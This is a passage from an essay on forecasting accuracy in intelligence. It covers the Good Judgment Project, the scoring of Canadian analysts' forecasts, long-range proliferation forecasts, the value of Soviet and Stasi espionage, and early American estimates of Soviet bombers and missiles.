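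Mellers and colleagues report that accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with training and 0.30 with teamwork. If the groups were of similar size, the average trained forecaster was about a third of a standard deviation more accurate than the average untrained one, and the average team member was about six tenths more accurate than the average person working alone. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, so working in a team predicted accuracy somewhat better than intelligence did. But nearly all the forecasters were bright, and intelligence would probably have had a stronger effect in a group with a wider range of ability. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of abstract reasoning fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice made up for some of the difference in ability.

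After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters into five elite teams. It called them superforecasters, a term for people whose tournament records are repeatedly among the best, and researchers now measure AI forecasters against them. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by AI Impacts, collects Tetlock's own figures for the gains in accuracy, which seem to be reductions in the Brier score. Ordinary teams beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. The advantage of markets over teams looks doubtful, because *Crowd Prediction Systems* found the two statistically tied. But it also found that small elite crowds outperformed large ones, so the gain from selecting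 good forecasters looks more solid.

The way the project combined forecasts also made them more accurate. Its algorithm gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The second step makes sense when several people each reach 70% for partly different reasons, because their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. According to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, the project's forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four other teams.

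These methods are published and inexpensive. A government that adopted them might gain a forecasting advantage, but its rivals could adopt them too.

### The claim about secret information

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. David Ignatius made the figure public in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, citing a participant in the project.

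Writers who repeat the claim usually rely on a later, unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and his co-workers. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's most accurate method with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, in which American analysts traded points on a classified network. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's method had an error score of 0.15 against the market's 0.23, or 34.7% less. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. He must have had another source, perhaps results from the year before, but nobody has publicly identified it.

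The winning method in Goldstein's study combined the forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters through the project's algorithm, so the study did not test superforecasters on their own. Goldstein's group picked this method as the best of about twenty after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, noticed a more serious problem, which is that the project's and the analysts' forecasts were combined differently. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Arb therefore thinks that the algorithm explains part of the 34.7%, and that the analysts might have closed much of the gap if their forecasts had been combined in the same way.

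One reader commented on Arb's article that there were other possible explanations, such as that the project paid its volunteers, or that analysts may trust information too much because it is secret. Goldstein's data cannot show which explanation is right. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler have since conceded that Good Judgment has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that imprecise wording on its website had added to the confusion. Members of the project had made the same mistake in a 2017 article, writing that superforecasters had outperformed the analysts by roughly 30%.

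When a good algorithm combined their forecasts, people using public information predicted these events better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with security clearances. When they traded in an ordinary prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. But the analysts could trade on any topic, so some may have traded outside their expertise, such as a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecasting the rouble. Secret information may also be much more useful when the answer depends on a plan that only a few people know.

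### Scoring what analysts write

Analysts spend most of their time writing reports, which are harder to score than market prices because they seldom contain numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 American reports and asked five experienced analysts what probability each report implied. The classified market's probabilities were closer to the outcome than the analysts' readings of the reports, by an average of 11.4 percentage points.

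The Canadian defence researcher David Mandel reanalysed their data in *Too soon to tell* (2019). He found that the forecasts the five readers made before opening each report were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. The probabilities they read into the reports were less accurate, scoring 0.252. The reports also looked more accurate when interpreted by good forecasters than by poor ones, so the original study may have measured the five readers more than the reports. It still suggests that readers who have to guess what a report means will often guess badly.

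The Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat avoided this problem by attaching a numerical probability to most of its forecasts in internal drafts from 2005 to 2011. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts by 15 analysts, after outside experts had checked what happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't.

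The average Brier score was 0.074. Such a score has three parts, which come from the uncertainty of the events, the forecaster's discrimination and the forecaster's miscalibration:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts would have scored 0.240 if they had given every event the same average probability, as the steady analyst did in the example of the border crises. Their discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, or 76%, while the careful analyst in the example lowered a similar score by only 0.04. Poor calibration raised the analysts' score by 0.016.

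Mandel and Barnes's second measure of discrimination was how often the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. They did so 94% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior ones, so experience helped a little. It was 97% for easier forecasts and 91% for harder ones, so the analysts did well even on questions that experts considered hard.

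Calibration was less impressive. The stated probabilities typically differed by about 13 percentage points from how often the events happened, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. They would have done better to write 90% where they wrote 75%, and 10% where they wrote 25%. They were most cautious on hard questions and those most important to policymakers. A government that hears 25% when the true chance is 10% may pay for protection it doesn't need. Stretching the probabilities towards 0% and 100% reduced the typical error to less than 5 points, but Mandel and Barnes used the same forecasts to choose how far to stretch them, and they advise other agencies to study their own record before copying the adjustment.

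The analysts may have chosen easy things to predict. One of their forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which is true of most countries most of the time. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined this possibility with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The reports' key judgements were as accurate as the rest. The near-certain forecasts, which should have been the easiest, were worse than the others at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. Even when Mandel and Barnes counted all 1,609 unscorable forecasts as 50%, the analysts did far better than various kinds of guesswork.

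This makes it unlikely that easy questions explain the whole result, but it doesn't show that the Canadians were better than the tournament's volunteers, because nobody outside the secretariat forecast the same events. The United States can't supply a comparison either, since its agencies don't systematically score their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman describe resistance to scoring among intelligence staff, many of whom prefer to have colleagues review a report critically. Without scores, it is hard to know which of two rival governments forecasts better.

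The Canadian policymakers never saw the analysts' numerical probabilities, because the division left them out of its finished reports. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this research and finds that accuracy drops substantially if readers interpret words such as "probably" in their own way. Decision-makers can therefore come away with a less accurate forecast than the one the analysts made.

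### How accuracy fades with time

The tournament's questions mostly closed within months, while rivalries between states last for decades. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had asked specialists about events one to five years ahead. They struggled to beat forecasters from other fields, or a simple projection of past rates of change in leadership, policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that varied by region and subject.

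Many readers of Tetlock's 2005 book concluded that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject that conclusion and add that the book had no evidence on whether forecasts beyond five years were futile. Tetlock had already collected forecasts that could provide such evidence. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked specialists and well-informed generalists which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he had also asked about border changes. By 2022, enough time had passed to score all the answers.

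*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results on the scale that Mandel and Barnes used, where guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 98% | 97% |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 93% | 89% |
| Border changes, both groups | 86% | 75% |

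If a government had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast for a country reached 30%, it would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. The specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea an average chance of 71% to 75% of proliferating within 25 years, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists were also less worried about Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the money and technology to build a bomb but did not.

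Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, suggests that long forecasts work where the causes are regular. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain materials, skills, money and a government that wants one. Specialists can check these conditions decades ahead, and most change slowly. Borders change for too many reasons, and someone who understands secession in Sri Lanka may know nothing about Canada. In the study, expertise gave no advantage in forecasting border changes over any time horizon. Tetlock and his co-authors think that rankings of countries by economic output, life expectancy or corruption might also stay predictable, but they did not test this. They consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead.

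This partly contradicts Barak and Edelman, who expected the gap between brilliant and competent forecasters to shrink as the horizon lengthens. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' lead over the generalists grew from 5 points at five years to 8 points at twenty-five. Knowledge of a stable process can stay useful for decades. Barak and Edelman's expectation fits the border forecasts better, since these lost much of their accuracy and specialists had no lead to begin with.

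Tetlock and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which long-range forecasting had a fair chance of working. Only a few countries acquired nuclear weapons, so one more or one fewer could change the result. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring them, and would have kept their lead if it had. If Arab states had then built their own in response, the lead would have shrunk quickly.

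Long forecasts also require arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Over a century it is 63%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100% for the century, and averaging them gives 1%. An analyst who judges a country's yearly risk correctly can therefore still give a poor long-range forecast.

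### Did better forecasts change policy?

Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who studies intelligence, doubts that even good strategic analysis has much influence. In *Why strategic intelligence analysis has limited influence on American foreign policy* (2017), he argues that analysts duplicate judgements policymakers make themselves. A president or secretary of state also reads the news, talks to foreign leaders and forms a view of what they want. Analysts who agree with that view add little, and when they disagree, policymakers tend to trust their own judgement. Marrin's argument is most convincing for broad questions, such as whether a rival is hostile or merely frightened. It is weaker for facts that no president can know without spies or satellites, such as the number of missiles at a base.

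Policymakers may also misunderstand the advice they get. In early 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that he had put the chance of success at about 30 percent. President Kennedy took "fair chance" as encouragement. In April some 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy later resented his military advisers for not expressing their doubts more clearly.

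This story does not prove that a number would have stopped the invasion, though writers on intelligence often use it to argue for numbers. It is a good argument for them, because the difference between 30% and, say, 60% could change almost anyone's decision. But the chiefs had reviewed a landing near the town of Trinidad, and Kennedy then had the CIA move it to a quieter place and later cancelled an air strike meant to protect it. The chiefs had also written that even a partial success could help to bring Castro down, so a president who wanted to be rid of him might have accepted a 30% chance.

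Fifty years later, the intelligence services had a source of clear numerical forecasts and hardly used it. Their classified prediction market opened in 2010 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports an estimate that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took charge of the market for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency should not run a permanent service, and the funding ended in 2020. Analysts also received training material from the Good Judgment Project, but nobody Samotin and her colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from the project's kind of poll into a finished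 report.

In interviews about how such tools could become permanent, 15 of 25 officials who knew these projects pointed to bureaucratic obstacles. No office was responsible for the forecasts, analysts gained nothing by using them, and a record of scores would show who had been wrong. Fourteen mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers, and twelve thought that people didn't know how accurate the tools were. One former analyst had assumed that the prediction market was for bored colleagues without a real job. Only two complained that the tools were hard to use, and two that they were hard to trust without seeing the reasoning. The officials were not a random sample and may be wrong about the causes, but they had seen the projects first-hand.

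One commentator on Tetlock's long-range study said that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is sometimes true, though it depends on the downsides of acting. A better complaint is that forecasters were asked the wrong questions. The political scientist Paul Poast, another commentator on the study, notes that policymakers would rather know what could raise or lower the risk of an Iranian bomb than hear that the risk is 30%. Tetlock and colleagues largely agree. The tournament did include some conditional questions, such as whether North Korea would test another device if a UN committee did or did not add names to its sanctions list. But even perfect conditional forecasts would not have shown what effect the sanctions had.

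Supporters of the tools reply that governments never tried them properly, so their small effect on policy doesn't show that accuracy is useless. Many of the officials thought one powerful sponsor could have changed the outcome, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in the president's daily briefing. Fifteen of the 25 officials would require analysts to mention such forecasts and explain any disagreement. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by the policy group fp21, quotes a report that calls it irresponsible to ignore methods that have improved so much.

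This reply is fair, but it doesn't refute Marrin. Presidents and ministers could have asked for these forecasts at any time during those ten years. If they didn't ask because they had never heard of the forecasts, the supporters are right, and better publicity would help. If they preferred their own judgement, their lack of interest is what Marrin would predict. The interviews contain some evidence for both explanations.

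Tetlock was fairly hopeful. At a talk that Long Now (2015) summarised, he gave a 70% chance that within ten years National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed written judgements of US intelligence agencies, would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities as in 2005. Most of the recent estimates are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether he was right.

Britain has gone further in using the tools. *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an article in Arc Digital, describes an internal government site where civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff make anonymous forecasts. Even heavy use of such a site would not show that it affects policy. A government could test this by having ministers write down what they intend to do, showing the forecasts to a randomly chosen half of them, and counting how many in each half change their minds.

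## Soviet and East German espionage

The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project had to predict foreign governments' actions from public information, whereas Soviet leaders could often read those governments' secret papers. Soviet leaders still lost the Cold War, their contest with the United States and its allies from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### What the spies could read

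In *Did intelligence matter in the Cold War?* (Herman, McDonald and Mastny, 2006), the historian Vojtech Mastny judges that by the end of the 1940s Soviet agents could obtain almost any Western government secret worth having. He attributes this mainly to well-placed Westerners who believed in communism, and less to the skill of Soviet officers. Kim Philby, for example, was British intelligence's liaison with the CIA in Washington, and Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy there, saw correspondence between the British and American leaders. Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951, and Philby lost his post under suspicion. East German spies later gave Moscow similar access to the West German government and NATO headquarters.

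In Mastny's view, the most important thing Stalin's spies could tell him was that no Western attack was imminent. Stalin thought he could delay a war with the capitalist countries, perhaps indefinitely. His armed forces still roughly doubled between 1948 and his death in 1953, partly in response to Western rearmament during the Korean War, even though a government that knows it is safe for now can spend less on defense.

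In the 1970s, Leonid Brezhnev's government received accurate and reassuring reports about NATO's plans and internal quarrels. From these it wrongly concluded that the world balance of power was moving irreversibly in its favour. When relations with the West worsened in the middle of the decade, the spies could not give their leaders a satisfactory explanation, because the Kremlin refused to accept that its own operations in the Third World might be to blame. The spying itself also sometimes did harm. In 1974 West Germany discovered an East German agent in the office of its chancellor, Willy Brandt, who resigned even though Moscow had very much wanted him to stay.

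### The warnings of 1941

The best-known Soviet intelligence failure came before the Cold War, when Germany invaded in June 1941. *What Stalin Knew*, a Publishers Weekly review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, lists the advance evidence: spies in the German government had sent details of the plans, Britain and the United States had passed on warnings, and agents in Eastern Europe had watched millions of German soldiers move east. Stalin insisted that Hitler would not attack him before conquering Britain. According to *Stalin's Bad Days*, a review of the same book in The New York Sun, he ignored hundreds of warnings and punished many of the people who brought them.

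Stalin's theory had some basis, since Germany had lost the previous war after fighting on two fronts. Some of the warnings also gave dates that passed without an attack. But his officials had strong reasons not to challenge him. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, told him that reports of a German attack that spring were probably British or German disinformation. Stalin had dismissed Golikov's more outspoken predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, in 1940, and the secret police shot Proskurov in October 1941.

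On the first day of the invasion, the Germans destroyed about 1,200 Soviet aircraft, most of them on the ground. A few days' notice would have saved many of these aircraft, but it might not have stopped the German advance, because the Red Army was still reorganising and Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of its senior officers.

Later that year Stalin believed his spies, with much better results. Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who secretly worked for Soviet military intelligence, had friends in the German embassy and a source close to the Japanese prime minister. In September he reported that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union that year. Mastny thinks the resulting transfer of troops to the German front probably saved the country from defeat. Divisions from Siberia and the Far East helped defend Moscow that autumn and took part in the counter-attack in December.

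This account may slightly overstate the spies' importance. Stalin had begun to move divisions west before Sorge's report, and he kept a large army in the Far East throughout the war. With the Germans approaching Moscow, he might have risked the transfers without the report. Sorge's report is still the strongest case in the Soviet record for the value of a forecast. Stalin had troops and a railway to move them, and Japan could not exploit his decision in time. Stalin had dismissed Sorge's earlier warning of the German invasion, so the main change was his willingness to believe him.

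### The atomic bomb

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved one or two years, since Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it by 1951 or 1952. They tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951. This fits his estimate, although by then they had also learned from building the copy.

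The stolen atomic bomb design did not help the Soviet Union more because design was only part of the problem. The country was short of uranium and had to build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, also feared that the Americans had planted false information, so he made his scientists check the stolen results by repeating much of the work.

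Mastny credits the bomb with making the Soviet Union a rival superpower, but he sees "an air of futility" about the achievement, because it fuelled an inconclusive arms race and left large areas contaminated. That judgement is harsh, given how vulnerable the Soviet Union would have felt without nuclear weapons. But spying only brought the bomb forward by a year or two. That gave Moscow little it could use, because at the end of 1950 the Soviet Union had perhaps five bombs and the United States had about 300.

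### Korea and Berlin

In early 1950 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, wanted Stalin's approval to invade the South. Stalin hesitated and then agreed, assuming that the United States would not intervene. The evidence supported him. American military planners did not think South Korea was worth a major war, and in January Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had publicly left it outside the line in Asia that American forces would defend. North Korea invaded on 25 June, and within a week President Truman had ordered American troops to fight. Mastny points out that the United States had not been ready to intervene when the invasion began, and that even Truman could not have predicted the change.

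Soviet spies could not have reported Truman's decision to intervene in Korea before he made it. Better access to American plans would probably have made Stalin more confident in his mistaken forecast that the United States would stay out. A careful forecaster might have reasoned that governments sometimes abandon their plans after a shock, and put the chance of intervention at 30%. That might have been enough to deter Stalin, who was hesitant, but the estimate would have required judgement about how people react, which stolen documents do not supply.

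Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, had the same difficulty in 1962, when he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He knew the Americans' capabilities but not how they would respond, because President Kennedy and his advisers worked that out only after discovering the missiles.

Intelligence encouraged Khrushchev both to increase the pressure over Berlin and to hold back. West Berlin was under American, British and French protection but lay deep inside East Germany. From 1958, Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' right of access. After Kennedy took office in 1961, Soviet intelligence reported that the people around him were pressing him to make concessions, which encouraged Khrushchev to increase the pressure. But Moscow also had a French agent on the allied committee planning for a confrontation. Through him, it could learn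 that the Western powers had not ruled out force, and that their options included exploding a nuclear bomb at high altitude as a demonstration. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August, Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October, and he never signed the treaty.

Mastny calls this effect perverse because an intelligence success made it harder for Khrushchev to get what he wanted in Germany. But I think the information was valuable because it discouraged a gamble that might have started a nuclear war.

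The leak also helped the West, because Western threats were more believable to someone who had seen the secret plans behind them. Nobody has shown how much weight Khrushchev gave to these reports, but better information on one side can benefit both sides when they want to avoid the same disaster.

### How fear and ideology bent the reports

Even accurate documents did not always change Soviet minds. In 1959 Marshal Ivan Konev, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's armies, had to explain to senior officers why they should plan an offensive when NATO's plans were defensive. According to Mastny, Konev argued that NATO had planned its defence on the false assumption that the socialist states would attack. He said the socialist states should plan on the correct assumption that NATO would attack because it was capitalist, a claim that no stolen plan could have refuted.

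Raymond Garthoff writes in *The Image of the Enemy* (edited by Paul Maddrell, 2015) that Soviet intelligence services were under pressure to send reports that matched their leaders' hostility to the United States, and that these reports then strengthened the hostility. He thinks Soviet leaders' in-person meetings with American leaders did more to reduce this hostility than intelligence did.

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, ordered his officers around the world to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Andropov believed that the capitalist system was in a deepening crisis and that its leaders might start a war to escape it. KGB officers in London had to report things like how many lights were on in government buildings at night.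 Oleg Gordievsky, one of those officers and secretly a British agent, later said his colleagues did not believe in the danger but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them.

Such signs are weak evidence of a coming attack. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1 in 1,000, and that lights burn late in 90% of months before an attack and 30% of ordinary months. Seeing the lights then raises the chance of attack only to about 3 in 1,000. An officer who reports every lit window and leaves out the nights when the windows are dark can make the danger seem far greater.

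In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Mastny finds that the Soviet Union took no notable precautions and that its general staff was not alarmed. An American presidential advisory board was more worried in a 1990 review, which became public in 2015, partly because Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on higher alert. East German intelligence officers later claimed to have kept the peace by assuring Moscow that NATO's intentions were peaceful, but the records they chose to save all portray NATO as aggressive.

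East German intelligence was somewhat more willing than the KGB to deliver unwelcome facts. But Maddrell argues in *The Image of the Enemy* that it would not give the country's leaders analysis that contradicted their thinking. The leaders received a great deal of information and had to make their own forecasts from it.

### Measuring the value of stolen technology

East German spies also stole industrial secrets, and in this case economists have been able to estimate the benefit. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of what its informants sent, and the database survived the state's collapse. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to examine whether spying helped East German industry catch up with West Germany's.

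Their earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data and method in detail. The database records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match 151,627 of these pieces to at least one of 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds concerned computers and electronics. Half of the 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, while the most productive, a source at the East German embassy in Washington codenamed Froebel, supplied 5,344.

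They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. For each sector, they compared the information received over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, for events that affected all sectors in a given year, for patent applications and for the size of the existing gap. The main result was:

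change in gap = −0.049 × (items received per million euros of output) + effects of the other factors

The gap is measured in logarithms, so small changes are close to percentages. If a sector received 1.4 more items per million euros of output (one standard deviation), its gap with West Germany narrowed by nearly 7% more over three years than it otherwise would have (−0.049 × 1.4 ≈ −0.069).

To address the possibility that the Stasi sent its spies to sectors that were about to catch up anyway, Glitz and Meyersson used only variation from informants already active in 1970, and then only variation from productive informants who stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The Stasi's information also did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which should not have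 benefited from it. The gap between East and West Germany narrowed because the East grew faster, with no detectable slowdown in the West.

Most of the information was probably useless. The Stasi graded some of it, and the 2.8% of graded items that it called "very valuable" had by far the largest estimated effect per item. Low-value items also seemed to help somewhat, which suggests that the grades or the estimates are unreliable. Spying worked best in sectors where East Germany was already fairly close to West Germany's level, presumably because its engineers could understand and use what they received.

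The working paper also simulated an East Germany without industrial espionage. The table converts the results into ratios of West German to East German productivity.

| Sector | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

In electronics, the Stasi's main target, East Germany fell further behind despite the spying, but it would have fallen much further behind without it.

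The published version estimates that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, compared with about 6% in the working paper. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The basic relationship hardly changed between the two versions. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports that the later estimate for one standard deviation is 7.3 percentage points, close to the earlier 6.9. The difference in the overall effect therefore probably comes mostly from the simulation. The size of the total benefit is much less certain than the existence of some benefit.

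The study also covers only 16 sectors, and its productivity figures depend on later reconstructions of East German statistics and on conversions from a currency with artificial prices. East Germany was a planned economy under a Western trade embargo, so it had few legal ways to obtain advanced technology. A country that can buy machines, license patents and send students abroad might gain less from theft.

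The historian Kristie Macrakis, drawing on the Stasi's files, judged the spying less favourably. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping*, she argues that it was mostly futile as a way to surpass the West in science and technology, and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation. Her conclusion is compatible with the economists' results, because she judges the spying by whether it helped East Germany overtake the West, while they compare it with having no spies. Meyersson himself, in remarks to *Science* that OODA Loop reproduces, called espionage a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

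These gains are not evidence that better forecasting helps a country, because a factory manager can use a stolen chemical process without predicting anyone's behaviour. The process also keeps working after the victim discovers the theft, whereas an enemy who learns that a war plan has been stolen will change it. Stolen technology does become outdated, though, so a country that relies on it has to keep stealing.

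### Why the gains were too small

East Germany gained far more from industrial espionage than it spent, but the gain closed only a small part of its productivity gap with West Germany. The head of the foreign intelligence branch later put its annual operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks, far less than any of the estimated benefits. If East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without spying, then spying had raised it by about 15%. If West German industry was 2.9 times as productive in 1989, East Germany would have needed more than seven further 15% gains, compounded, to catch up.

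Spying also weakened East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson found that sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. They allowed for this in their simulation by assuming that East Germany would have done more research of its own without spies, and they still found a benefit from spying. But the simulation cannot capture everything that engineers failed to learn because they copied.

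Microchips were the most expensive example. East Germany spent about 14 billion West German marks on its microelectronics industry. In the mid-1980s it secretly bought equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips from the Japanese company Toshiba. When Toshiba feared exposure and asked for the designs back, East German officials destroyed copies in front of its representatives and kept the originals. Yet each chip cost more than 500 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. The factories struggled to keep their production rooms clean enough, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy delayed production. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that technology stolen by the Soviet Union also often led to dead ends.

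The leaders were least willing to hear about problems at home. In 1981 the Stasi's economic analysts reported that the leadership's policies were ruining East German industry. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, had the report destroyed and made the analysts apologise. Some Western analysts noticed that the Soviet economy was also slowing, and better knowledge of NATO could not make it more productive.

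West Germany won its rivalry with East Germany despite having much worse intelligence. Its foreign intelligence service had no highly placed sources in East Germany, and Stasi officers boasted that most Western agents there were really working for them. According to Matthias Uhl's chapter in *The Image of the Enemy*, West German politicians paid almost no attention to the service's reports for most of the period. Helmut Kohl, chancellor from 1982, paid more attention and used them when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. By then West Germany had an economy that East Germans wanted to join.

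Mastny concludes that Soviet intelligence made some Cold War outcomes slightly better or worse but never changed the war's course. He had little access to Soviet archives, and *Intelligence in the Cold War* (2010) warns that most histories leave out intercepted communications, so he may underestimate what Moscow gained. But an undiscovered success would have to be very large to change his conclusion, because the most serious threats to Soviet power in Europe kept coming from inside the Soviet bloc. East Germans revolted in 1953 and Hungarians in 1956, and both revolts surprised Moscow. The Stasi failed to foresee the fall of the Wall despite having thousands of informants in the West.

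## American estimates of Soviet power and the strategies built on them

The United States had few agents in Moscow comparable to Philby or Maclean, so it had to estimate Soviet strength mostly from the outside. Its analysts made some expensive mistakes in the 1950s but later became much better at it. From the 1970s, some American officials also tried to base strategy on such estimates, choosing weapons partly for how they expected Moscow to respond. The United States won the rivalry, but that alone doesn't show that its analysts or strategists deserve credit for the victory.

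### Counting bombers and missiles

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with 700 to 800 long-range bombers, but the Soviets never deployed more than 150. Kenneth McDonald, a former chief historian of the CIA, describes in the study by Herman and colleagues how photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above 70,000 feet, corrected the mistake. The U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956, and by 1958 its pictures had shown that the "bomber gap" did not exist.

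Belief in a "missile gap" lasted longer. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For nearly four years afterwards, National Intelligence Estimates projected that the Soviet missile programme would be much larger and faster than the American one. The Air Force, which wanted more money for its own missiles, gave the most alarming figures. Senator John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Eisenhower administration in his 1960 presidential campaign.

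U-2 flights did not settle the question, because they had covered only part of the Soviet Union when a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960. That August the CIA launched its first successful Corona satellite, which returned more pictures of the Soviet Union than all U-2 flights combined. By late 1961 analysts could see that Soviet leaders had deployed only a few of their bulky first missiles and were waiting for a better model.

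Michael Herman, a former British intelligence official, points to a common cause of such errors. Early Western forecasts gave the number of weapons that Soviet industry could produce if the leaders made weapons a priority, but governments treated it as the number that industry would produce.

The correction came too late to cancel decisions that the false estimates had encouraged. The United States stationed missiles in Europe, and Kennedy enlarged the American missile programme after taking office, although his defence secretary had concluded within weeks that there was probably no gap. Herman argues that these decisions led to a Soviet build-up that exceeded American forecasts, and eventually to Ronald Reagan's rearmament in the 1980s. The later steps in this account are speculative, because Soviet generals had their own reasons for wanting as many missiles as the Americans had.

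Satellites made counts of Soviet weapons reliable. When the two governments exchanged figures for arms control agreements in the 1970s and 1980s, the Western estimates proved accurate in most respects. But analysts still argued about what the weapons were for. In 1969 the Pentagon claimed that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, could destroy America's land-based missiles in a surprise attack, and used this claim to argue for building a missile defence. CIA analysts disagreed, and had technical evidence that the missile's three warheads could not be aimed at separate targets. Under pressure from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, the CIA's director removed a paragraph denying that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first. The analysts were right about the warheads. The first Soviet missile with separately aimed warheads was a different model, which entered service in 1975.

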